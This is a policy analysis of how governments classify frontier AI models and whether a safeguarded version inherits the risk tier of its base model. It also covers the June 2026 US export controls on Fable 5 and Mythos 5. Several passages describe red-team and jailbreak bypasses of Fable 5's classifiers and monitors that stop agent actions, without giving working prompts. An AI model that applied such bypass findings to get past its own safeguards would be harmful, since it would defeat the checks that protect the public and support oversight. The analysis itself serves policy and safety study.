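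The risk of unauthorized action creates duties for both the weights and each release. The model itself must be trained not to take such actions and tested for whether it does. Each release also needs its own way of stopping the model, because an agent in a customer's network can reach different things from one in a sealed test. Even within one release, OpenAI's monitor for Astra works differently depending on how the model is accessed. When it pauses a task in ChatGPT, it may prompt the user to review the action, but a task run through the API stops.

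A problem with the weights should sometimes keep the public version off the market as well. A developer might be unable to protect the weights on all the servers a popular product needs, or might find that the model often attacks systems unprompted and that the developer's monitors can't reliably stop it. A regulator could then restrict Fable 5 for a stated failure and lift the restriction once the developer had fixed it.

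## How governments classify models, and what a modified model inherits

To regulate a model's weights separately from each release, a regulator would need separate legal categories for them. Governments have mostly written rules for "a model", which they identify by its abilities, the computing used to train it, or, indirectly, the size of its developer. Lawyers have to use these definitions to classify a safeguarded version such as Fable 5.

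### The US designation

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The threshold depends only on cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was bad at hacking would stay below it.

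Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Grammatically, the phrase refers to deciding where the threshold lies, and the order doesn't separately name anyone to apply that threshold to a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as giving the director both jobs, and objects that nobody outside the agencies could then catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while the agencies would still make the final decision.

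The order also sets up a voluntary program in which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

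The government's 30-day access period comes before a model's release to trusted partners, not its release to the public. If a company gives partners a restricted version first, the government will have seen the model before anyone else outside the company. But under a literal reading, the access period doesn't apply to a model that goes straight to the public.

Section 3(c) bars using that part of the order to create a mandatory license or permit for new models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes that it is the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, find no penalty for companies that stay out, but expect that those companies may be at a disadvantage when the government awards contracts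 or picks trusted partners.

A developer can decline to join the program, but the government can apparently still designate its model. Only the dealings with developers are voluntary, and the government sets the benchmark and the threshold. The order provides no way to contest a designation and states that it creates no enforceable rights against the United States. A company's model could therefore be designated based on a test the company isn't allowed to see. The designation places little burden on the company for now, but another agency could later attach duties to it.

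The NSA would find it hard to rate a model accurately without the developer's help, because it could test only the product on sale, with its safeguards on. A developer that didn't help might then get a lower score than one that gave the agency a helpful-only version of an identical model, so cooperating could put a developer at a disadvantage.

The order has no rule on safeguards or on versions of a model. Since the threshold concerns capabilities, the better reading is that testers should remove or bypass the safeguards, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would then share a designation. An official could still read "AI model" as the product a customer uses, including its safeguards. The designation is also not purely a warning, because another part of the order lists covered frontier models among the tools that agencies should, where appropriate, help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities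 to get.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies' 60 days ran out on August 1. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others three days later to end confusion about how the government would treat frontier models. According to Semafor, the White House said it had discussed a framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and had no plans to publish the details. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has since sued to obtain the framework under freedom-of-information law (IAPP, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, 2026).

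Officials could say whether they test a model with its safeguards on, and whether two versions count as one model, without revealing any test questions. There is a fair argument for keeping the tests secret, but it doesn't apply to these definitions. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass or fail them, and foreign states would learn which attacks worry the NSA. Semafor's columnist adds that there isn't much to hide yet, because the science of testing is so young, and that a government would want to keep a head start on offensive abilities private.

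Nothing public settles either point. Semafor reports that people familiar with the vetting told Politico it would cover only the top products of US developers and exempt lower-cost software. That might exempt a cheap model such as GPT-6 Luna, but it doesn't separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which cost the same. The June 2026 export controls covered both versions, but they predate the framework, so they are weak evidence of how it treats such a pair.

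### Systemic risk in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations, based on factors such as its test results, autonomy and number of users. The provider of a model with systemic risk (usually the company that developed it) must evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

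The presumption of systemic risk is based on how much computing was used to train the model, so safeguards and what the model has learned don't affect it. If a developer filters all the dangerous biology out of the training data, training will still take about as much computing, and the model will be presumed to pose systemic risk just as an unfiltered one would be.

A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". The provider of the filtered model might be able to argue this for biology, but the model would also have to be harmless in other areas, including cyberattack. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, points out that the Commission has broad discretion to decide which models match "the most advanced", and that this standard will change over time.

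Anthropic would struggle to argue that classifiers are a specific characteristic of Fable 5, because the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, and the classifiers leave those capabilities in the weights. The argument also fails because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are almost certainly one model under the Commission's guidelines, so Anthropic would have to show that the model is harmless with the cyber safeguards lifted.

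### Where one model ends and another begins

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) trace a model back to its large pre-training run, the first stage of training. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that anything the original provider later develops from that run, whether before or after the model goes on sale, is part of the same model's lifecycle and does not count as a new model.

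This is a strong form of tier inheritance. It covers guarded and restricted versions, as well as versions from which the provider has tried to remove a skill by unlearning. An unlearned version would legally be the same model even if determined retraining failed to bring the skill back. A smaller model that the provider trains from scratch would presumably have its own lifecycle and its own compute total. If the provider distilled it from a larger model, that total would include the compute used to generate the training data.

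If a person or company other than the original provider modifies a model, they become the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Technology's Legal Edge interprets the guidelines as a little more flexible. In its reading, the Commission judges case by case whether a change is significant, and passing the one-third mark creates a presumption that it is.

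If a modifier can't find out how much computing the original model took, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (a third of 10²⁵). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says that a modifier who exceeds this cutoff takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission. For models without systemic risk, the duties cover only the modification.

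The one-third test measures how much computing a modification used, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the modification is. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and someone else uses 10²² operations to train away its refusals. That is one three-thousandth of the original computing, far below the third that would make them a provider, but the model will now help with attacks it used to refuse. A company that used half the original computing to make the model safer would take on every duty of a provider.

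A low threshold would make thousands of small firms providers of frontier models just for adapting one to their own documents, which the Commission wants to avoid. But it could have kept the high threshold for ordinary changes and added a rule for modifications that remove safeguards.

### The test for a "similarly safe or safer" model

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest thing in any of these regimes to a written test for a safer version of a model. Companies can sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories define their own risk tiers, mainly by capability, and decide separately whether the risk is acceptable after safeguards. This is roughly Meta's two-entry arrangement.

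A signatory to the Code can skip some of the work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The comparison covers one systemic risk at a time. The reference model must normally have gone through the Code's full assessment and been found to have acceptable risk. The signatory must also know enough about how the reference model works and is protected, which is assumed if the signatory made it. There must be no other good reason to think the reference model is unsafe.

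The new model must then meet further conditions on how harm could happen, benchmark scores, and known differences between the two models. The Code would not compare Fable 5 with Mythos 5, since EU law treats them as one model, but its conditions can still serve as a test for versions of the same model. Two useful references for cyber risk are the older Opus 4.8 and the restricted Mythos 5, both assumed here, for the sake of argument, to qualify as safe.

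**No materially different route to harm.** The company must not foresee the model causing the harm in a way materially different from how the reference model could cause it. Fable 5 fails this condition when Opus 4.8 is the reference, because anyone who jailbreaks Fable 5 or steals its weights gets a model that is much better at writing exploits. It probably also fails when Mythos 5 is the reference, because Mythos 5 goes to vetted organizations, while Fable 5 is sold to customers who haven't been vetted, some of whom will try to jailbreak it.

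The new model must **score no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark**, apart from a negligible margin. The company can use quick, inexpensive tests to show this. With its classifiers on, Fable 5 would pass against either reference. With its safeguards off, it would still pass against Mythos 5, because their scores would be equal, but it would score far higher than Opus 4.8 and fail. Elsewhere, the Code expects evaluators to elicit a model's abilities as well as a realistic attacker could, which favors testing with the safeguards off.

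This condition is stricter than the reasoning Anthropic used when it treated Mythos Preview as an upper limit on the risk of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scored higher than Mythos Preview on a DNA-screening test, and if that test counts as relevant, Opus 4.8 would fail the condition for biological risk on that score alone.

**There must be no known difference that could foreseeably raise the risk.** The company has to consider the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards and affordances, which include the tools it can use and how widely it is released. Compared with Opus 4.8, Fable 5 fails this condition because of its capabilities. Compared with Mythos 5, it has better safeguards, which could lower the risk, and far more users, which could raise it. On a strict reading, one difference that could raise the risk is enough to fail. A company would no doubt prefer to weigh all the differences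 together, and might then conclude that the safeguards outweigh the wider release.

**No other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.** Red-team results can provide such grounds. The UK AI Security Institute's partial success in red-teaming Fable 5 is a reason to doubt that the classifiers reduce the model to the level of Opus 4.8.

Fable 5 therefore doesn't qualify as a safer model on cyber risk unless the company tests the product with its classifiers on and also ignores the difference in the weights. That seems right when Fable 5 is compared with Opus 4.8. It is more awkward when the comparison is with Mythos 5, because most people would call Fable 5, the guarded version, safer, and it fails mainly because the public can buy it. The conditions suit a smaller model from the same family much better, since it can score lower on every test without relying on external safeguards.

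A model that passes as similarly safe to a reference model gets fairly modest relief. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes an exemption from independent outside evaluation, and *Overview of the Code of Practice*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, mentions another from publishing summaries of safety documents. The model remains in the systemic-risk category. If the reference model later loses its status as safe, the company has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped. METR's (2025) sample safety framework for developers likewise puts risk tiers and similarly safe models in separate sections.

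The Code exempts a company from protecting a model's weights if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download. This is reasonable because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. Since the exemption depends on capability, better safeguards on Fable 5 would never trigger it. The company would have to show that a downloadable model was more capable than Fable 5 in general, not just on one cyber benchmark.

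### California and New York

U.S. states have gone further than Congress. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills have failed, while modest ones that follow what companies already do have become law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other material changes that a developer makes to an earlier model. If a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and trains it for another 2 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the result is a frontier model in California. If the company were a downstream modifier in the EU, it would stay below the one-third threshold, because the EU compares the added computing with the original model's, and the company added only 22%.

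SB 53 requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to publish a safety framework. The framework must cover how the company applies safeguards and the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. These thresholds may have several tiers, which the company defines itself. Safeguards don't affect whether a model counts as a frontier model.

SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

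That leaves the company to decide whether a change in safeguards counts as a substantial modification. It could reasonably argue that adding classifiers doesn't modify the model, because the weights stay the same. But by the same argument, lifting the classifiers for 200 organizations wouldn't modify it either, even though those users could then get more from the model. A sensible definition would treat removing a major safeguard as a substantial modification even when the weights haven't changed. Anthropic's joint system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 avoids much of the problem in practice, because it describes both versions.

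New York's RAISE Act originally had an explicit inheritance rule. In the text the legislature passed in June 2025, a frontier model was one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing to train. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million. The definition of distillation required the smaller model to have capabilities similar or equivalent to those of the larger one.

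The legislature recognized that a computing threshold misses distilled models. A company could spend $150 million on one model and $10 million on a smaller copy with most of its skill, and only the first would exceed the threshold. Under the original text, the smaller copy inherited the larger model's category unless it was too weak to have similar capabilities. The $5 million cutoff is harder to defend, since a distilled model that cost $4 million could be just as dangerous, and distillation keeps getting cheaper.

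When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed on amendments to align it with California's SB 53. California's definition is based on the amount of computing used in training and has no separate clause for distillation. Under that definition, a small distilled model stays outside the category unless its own training passes 10²⁶ operations, however much it learned from its parent. The amendments give companies a common standard for the two states, but they remove the only rule in these texts that classifies a model by the model it was distilled from.

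### A federal bill and the White House accord

Congress has not passed a comparable law. One bill, the FRONTIER Act, would place its main duties on companies. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, each "very large frontier developer" would have to hire a licensed independent verifier to keep checking its safeguards. Large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they use only internally. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. Because these duties depend on the company's size, a company couldn't escape them by calling one version of its model safer.

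On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the accord's four measures: internal controls during training and deployment, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The companies would apply these measures to their advanced models generally, with no tiers, no threshold, and no distinction between versions.

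*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standard they use. An auditor could therefore examine Fable 5 with or without its classifiers and still comply. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported in December that Democrats would have a chance to set rules when they take control of Congress in 2027, though they would face Trump's resistance to anything that might slow the industry.

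### A hazard scale modeled on nuclear sites and laboratories

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper from November 2026, proposes a government scale of hazard levels for AI models, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defense, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale and the safeguards for each level within six months. Federal examiners based inside the companies would test whether each model's safeguards match its level.

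The paper leaves unclear whether a model's level depends on its safeguards. Its principle that riskier models need stronger protections suggests that officials would set the level before choosing the safeguards. The paper bases its approach on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), both of which help clarify this question.

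The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities by how far damage from an accident could reach. An accident could cause significant damage beyond the site in Category 1, on the site in Category 2, and only close to the material in Category 3. For most facilities, the category depends on the amount of radioactive material. Under the department's 1992 standard, 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 put a facility in Category 3 and 900 grams put it in Category 2.

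Analysts set the category by considering an "unmitigated" release. They may take into account the material's form and location and what could disperse it, but not ventilation systems or fire sprinklers meant to stop a release. A building that holds plutonium therefore doesn't move to a lower category because it has good sprinklers, and on the same principle Fable 5 wouldn't move to a lower tier because of its classifiers.

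As an exception, analysts can leave material in certain sealed sources and shipping containers out of the total. These sources and containers have to pass demanding physical tests, and they protect the material without anyone operating them. A classifier is much more like a sprinkler, since it has to work every time and someone can switch it off. The case for an exception is stronger for a model that never learned the dangerous skill, although such a model is more like a smaller amount of plutonium than a stronger container.

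Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4 and describe the precautions in a laboratory rather than how dangerous a microbe is. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels copied this feature, and both scales get mistaken for grades of danger. A separate scale of risk groups classifies microbes by how badly they harm people and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. A microbe's risk group therefore reflects society's defenses, but not the locks and air filters of the laboratory that holds it.

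Laboratories then choose precautions based on both the microbe and the work. During the COVID-19 pandemic, CDC guidance allowed routine testing of patient samples at biosafety level 2, but growing the virus required level 3. This resembles a single capability tier with different duties for different releases. If officials copied the system faithfully, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would share a risk group, and each would need precautions suited to its users.

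A weakened microbe, however, can be placed at a lower level. CDC guidance puts ordinary yellow fever virus at level 3 and the vaccine strain at level 2, because the vaccine strain itself is less dangerous. The US rules on especially dangerous microbes and toxins, known as select agents, also let scientists apply, with evidence, to have a weakened strain excluded. If anyone later restores the strain's ability to cause disease, the full rules apply again. An AI version of this rule would let a developer apply for a lower tier after removing a skill, and would cancel the lower tier if further training brought the skill back.

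The comparison is limited because tests of an AI model are much less conclusive than weighing plutonium or checking a vaccine strain's long record in people. Officials would therefore have to place some models in a level as a precaution. They would also have to revise the scale much faster than the Department of Energy revises its standards.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | What puts a model in the category | Do safeguards affect the category? | What happens to a modified version |
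|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Passing a classified threshold for cyber capability | No public rule; the focus on capability suggests not | No public rule |
| EU AI Act and guidelines | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | Not under the presumption; classifiers are unlikely to rebut it | The provider's later versions are the same model; an outsider becomes provider of a new one above a third of the original computing |
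| EU Code of Practice | Signatories' own tiers, mainly by capability | They count when the company decides whether the risk is acceptable | A "similarly safe or safer" model skips some duties but keeps its legal category |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later changes | No | A new report if the change is substantial by the developer's own criteria |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, or distillation from such a model | No | A distilled model with similar capabilities inherits the category if it cost over $5 million |
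| New York, RAISE Act after the amendments | Aligned with California | No | On California's approach, distillation alone doesn't pass on the category |
| White House accord | No categories | Not applicable | No rule |
| Hazard-scale proposal | Hazard levels that federal agencies would write | Probably not, if it follows its nuclear and biological models | Not specified; the rules for weakened microbes offer a precedent |

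## The June 2026 export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, his administration used export law to restrict both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export law has no tiers for AI models and no rule about their safeguards. Officials put both versions under one control and then lifted it for each at a different time, so the episode is the main test so far of whether a government will treat a safeguarded version like the model it is built on.

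### From launch to recall

Anthropic launched both versions on Tuesday, June 9. It had told the government the date several times and nobody had objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and notified Anthropic.

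According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the finding reached the White House on June 11, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on a call about something else. Officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

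According to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes at 1 p.m. on June 12 to take both models down. Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor and left the models up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's central sentence, which required a license to export or transfer "the Mythos or Fable models" to any country or any "foreign person". That term covers people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's staff.

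Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Opus 4.8 and its other models stayed available. Willison used a script to query Fable 5 about once a minute, and the answers stopped at 9:59 p.m. (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*).

Talks followed almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30.

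| Date | Fable 5 (guarded version) | Mythos 5 (restricted version) |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | On sale to the public | Available to Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | License required for every foreign person; Anthropic switches it off for everyone | The same |
| June 26 | No change | No license required for listed organizations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's |
| June 30 | Controls withdrawn | Controls withdrawn |
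| July 1 | Back on sale worldwide | Back at a set of US organizations, with wider access still under discussion |

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick cited two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations covers products that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. If the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finds the risk unacceptable, it can send a company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately, without public consultation.

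The second power, Section 744.22, is a poor match for the letter's requirement. It covers military intelligence in a few countries, but Lutnick's requirement applied to every foreign person in the world, whatever they wanted the model for. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented, though it accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis. The government could answer that a narrower rule would not have worked, because a foreign agent can easily pose as a customer from a friendly country.

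More basically, Anthropic may not have been exporting anything. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable 5 customer sends questions and gets answers without ever seeing the weights or the code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power.

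The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory could use its access to distill the model, which would amount to a transfer of the technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, with a lot of work, but the deemed-export rule still excludes finished programs. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing a program a release of its source code, it's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model a transfer of its technology.

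Lawyers disagree about how weak the government's legal position was. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, and said much depended on what Commerce meant to control. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities: the weights, the dangerous outputs, and access to the running model. The choice among them largely determines whether the law can treat Fable 5 differently from Mythos 5.

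If Commerce controls the weights, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same item, regardless of the classifiers. This fits the law well, because the weights are the technology itself. But customers never receive the weights, so the rule would affect hardly anyone except Anthropic's foreign employees, and Anthropic would need some of them to repair the safeguards.

If Commerce instead controls dangerous outputs, such as working attack code, the two versions differ to the extent that Fable 5's classifiers stop those outputs. A ban on all foreign access goes further, because it also blocks harmless uses such as help with spreadsheets. Commerce would have to justify the ban by arguing that nobody can rely on the safeguards, which was the fact in dispute. The quality of the safeguards therefore matters under the theories that restrict customers, which do not include the theory that treats both versions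 alike.

The regulations also exempt software that is widely available to the public. The Harvard Law Review essay describes this exemption as a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid the controls. If it applied to a hosted model at all, it would surely help Fable 5 more than Mythos 5, which only vetted organizations could use. That would be an odd result for a security rule, because a developer could weaken the government's case by selling to more people.

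On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the directive. Commerce withdrew it a week later, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the export question.

### What the Amazon researchers found

Amazon has not published the report that led to the export controls. According to Anthropic, the researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read the report because Anthropic asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had deliberately put flaws.

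Anthropic then gave the same material to weaker models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration. Because the jailbreak added no capability, it would get the lowest rating on the severity scale that Anthropic later drafted.

This is good evidence that the report itself gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the bypass. All the models could do these tasks, so success at them can't show whether the bypass gave access only to Fable 5's basic abilities or also to its advanced ones. Testing that would require using the bypass on a target that Mythos 5 can exploit and Opus 4.8 can't. Anthropic states that the bypass exposed no Mythos-level ability, but its account doesn't describe such a test.

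Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Fable 5 could produce a "proof of concept", which shows that a flaw is real, but that only the Mythos models could turn one into a complete automated attack. He added that Amazon wasn't claiming to have got Fable 5 to search something as large as the Linux kernel for flaws. His description of the products is fair, but the difference lasts only as long as the safeguards hold, and the officials doubted that they would.

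The UK AI Security Institute's testers had already found a partial bypass, so another should not have surprised anyone. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though that is little evidence that it would block new ones. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tried both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong".

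CAISI does not appear to have published any assessment of its own, though its view of the old safeguards bears directly on whether the controls were justified. If its researchers already thought those safeguards were strong on June 12, Lutnick acted against the opinion of his own department's experts, but they may equally have reached that view later. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the action rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI.

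### The officials' case

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The Amazon report suggested they could do so through a product on open sale. Officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could get past the safeguards within days, an adversary could too.

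By this reasoning, it hardly matters that Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit, because an attacker who got further past its safeguards would still have only a weak model. An attacker who got further past Fable 5's safeguards would have the full capabilities of Mythos 5, so even a first bypass that yields nothing dangerous is a warning. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Any model at or above that bar would have to go through the administration.

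Officials also expected the restriction to be short. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) cites one who said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This is a decent argument for a pause even if the Amazon report is not alarming in itself, because a company can recover from a few weeks of lost sales, but a foreign intelligence service's use of an exploit can't be undone.

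Some officials claimed much more. They told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Neither Anthropic's description of the Amazon report nor Moussouris's supports this. The other five companies may have reported a more serious problem to the government, but no public evidence shows that they did.

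The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix the jailbreak or to withdraw the model. A senior official told Politico, as quoted by IAPP, that the controls came only after hours of "begging them". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that the first call contained no details, only a demand to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Both accounts could be partly true, since Anthropic may have declined to withdraw the model by that deadline but been willing to fix it.

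Officials reportedly later demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. No developer can currently provide those, so if that was the condition for returning Fable 5 to the market, officials must have relaxed it by June 30.

### The case for leaving Fable 5 on sale

On the night of the recall, Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that safeguards and monitoring brought Fable 5's risk down to about that of models already on the market. It also argued that no company could release a model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall it. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law.

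Later that month Anthropic said that Fable 5 has no unique offensive capability because of its safeguards. This is a claim about residual risk, while the officials were talking about the capability tier, so both could be right. The underlying disagreement was about how much a partial bypass should lower confidence in the safeguards, and neither side has published evidence that would settle it.

Moussouris rejected the word "bypass". She said the researchers had asked for help finding a flaw, repairing it and testing the repair, the kind of help defenders need every day. She warned that the behavior could not meaningfully be fixed and that any attempt would make the model worse for defense. She was only partly right, because Anthropic did block the technique. But the new classifier also blocks more routine coding and debugging, which is roughly the harm she had predicted.

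More than 80 security executives and experts soon signed the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, asking Lutnick to lift the controls. They accepted that the Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into weapons, but denied that the models were uniquely good at it. They argued that the controls took the best tools from defenders while Chinese open models were only months behind. They also asked that any future rules rest on scientific tests and give companies time to fix problems.

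The signers know the field well, but most had not read the Amazon report when they signed. They also went further than Anthropic, which says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model. Published tests support Anthropic's claim, at least for writing exploits. If the signers are right, neither version belongs in a special category, but if Anthropic is right, Mythos 5 does, and Fable 5 can be treated differently only because of its safeguards.

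Other critics objected to the government's choice of export controls. In the Financial Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued that the controls deny allied governments access to such models just when they should be using them to defend themselves.

Members of Congress mostly asked to see the evidence. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said that restrictions on exporting frontier models may sometimes be warranted but need a transparent process with consistent standards. He also wondered whether hostility toward Anthropic had played a part in the controls. The company was already in court with the Pentagon after refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous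 weapons. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the controls.

On June 18, Representative Sam Liccardo and three colleagues from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked which technical evaluations the decision was based on, whether other public models had the same ability, and whether Commerce had tested all models against one standard. They also asked what would lead Commerce to lift the controls, and whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that letters like the one Commerce sent don't require one.

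### What the letters imply for tier inheritance

At first sight, the June 12 letter is a clear case of a safeguarded version keeping the tier of the model it is built on. Lutnick named both versions, imposed the same requirement on them and made no allowance for Fable 5's classifiers. That fits the official's remark about a bar that Mythos had set, which Fable 5 would also exceed if testers ignored its safeguards.

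But the Amazon report gave no reason to restrict Mythos 5, because Mythos 5 users already had the abilities that a jailbreak of Fable 5 might expose. Officials seem to have worried separately about who those users were. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the White House acted partly on suspicions that a group linked to China had got access to Mythos. Anthropic says the White House never mentioned this in their talks about the jailbreak.

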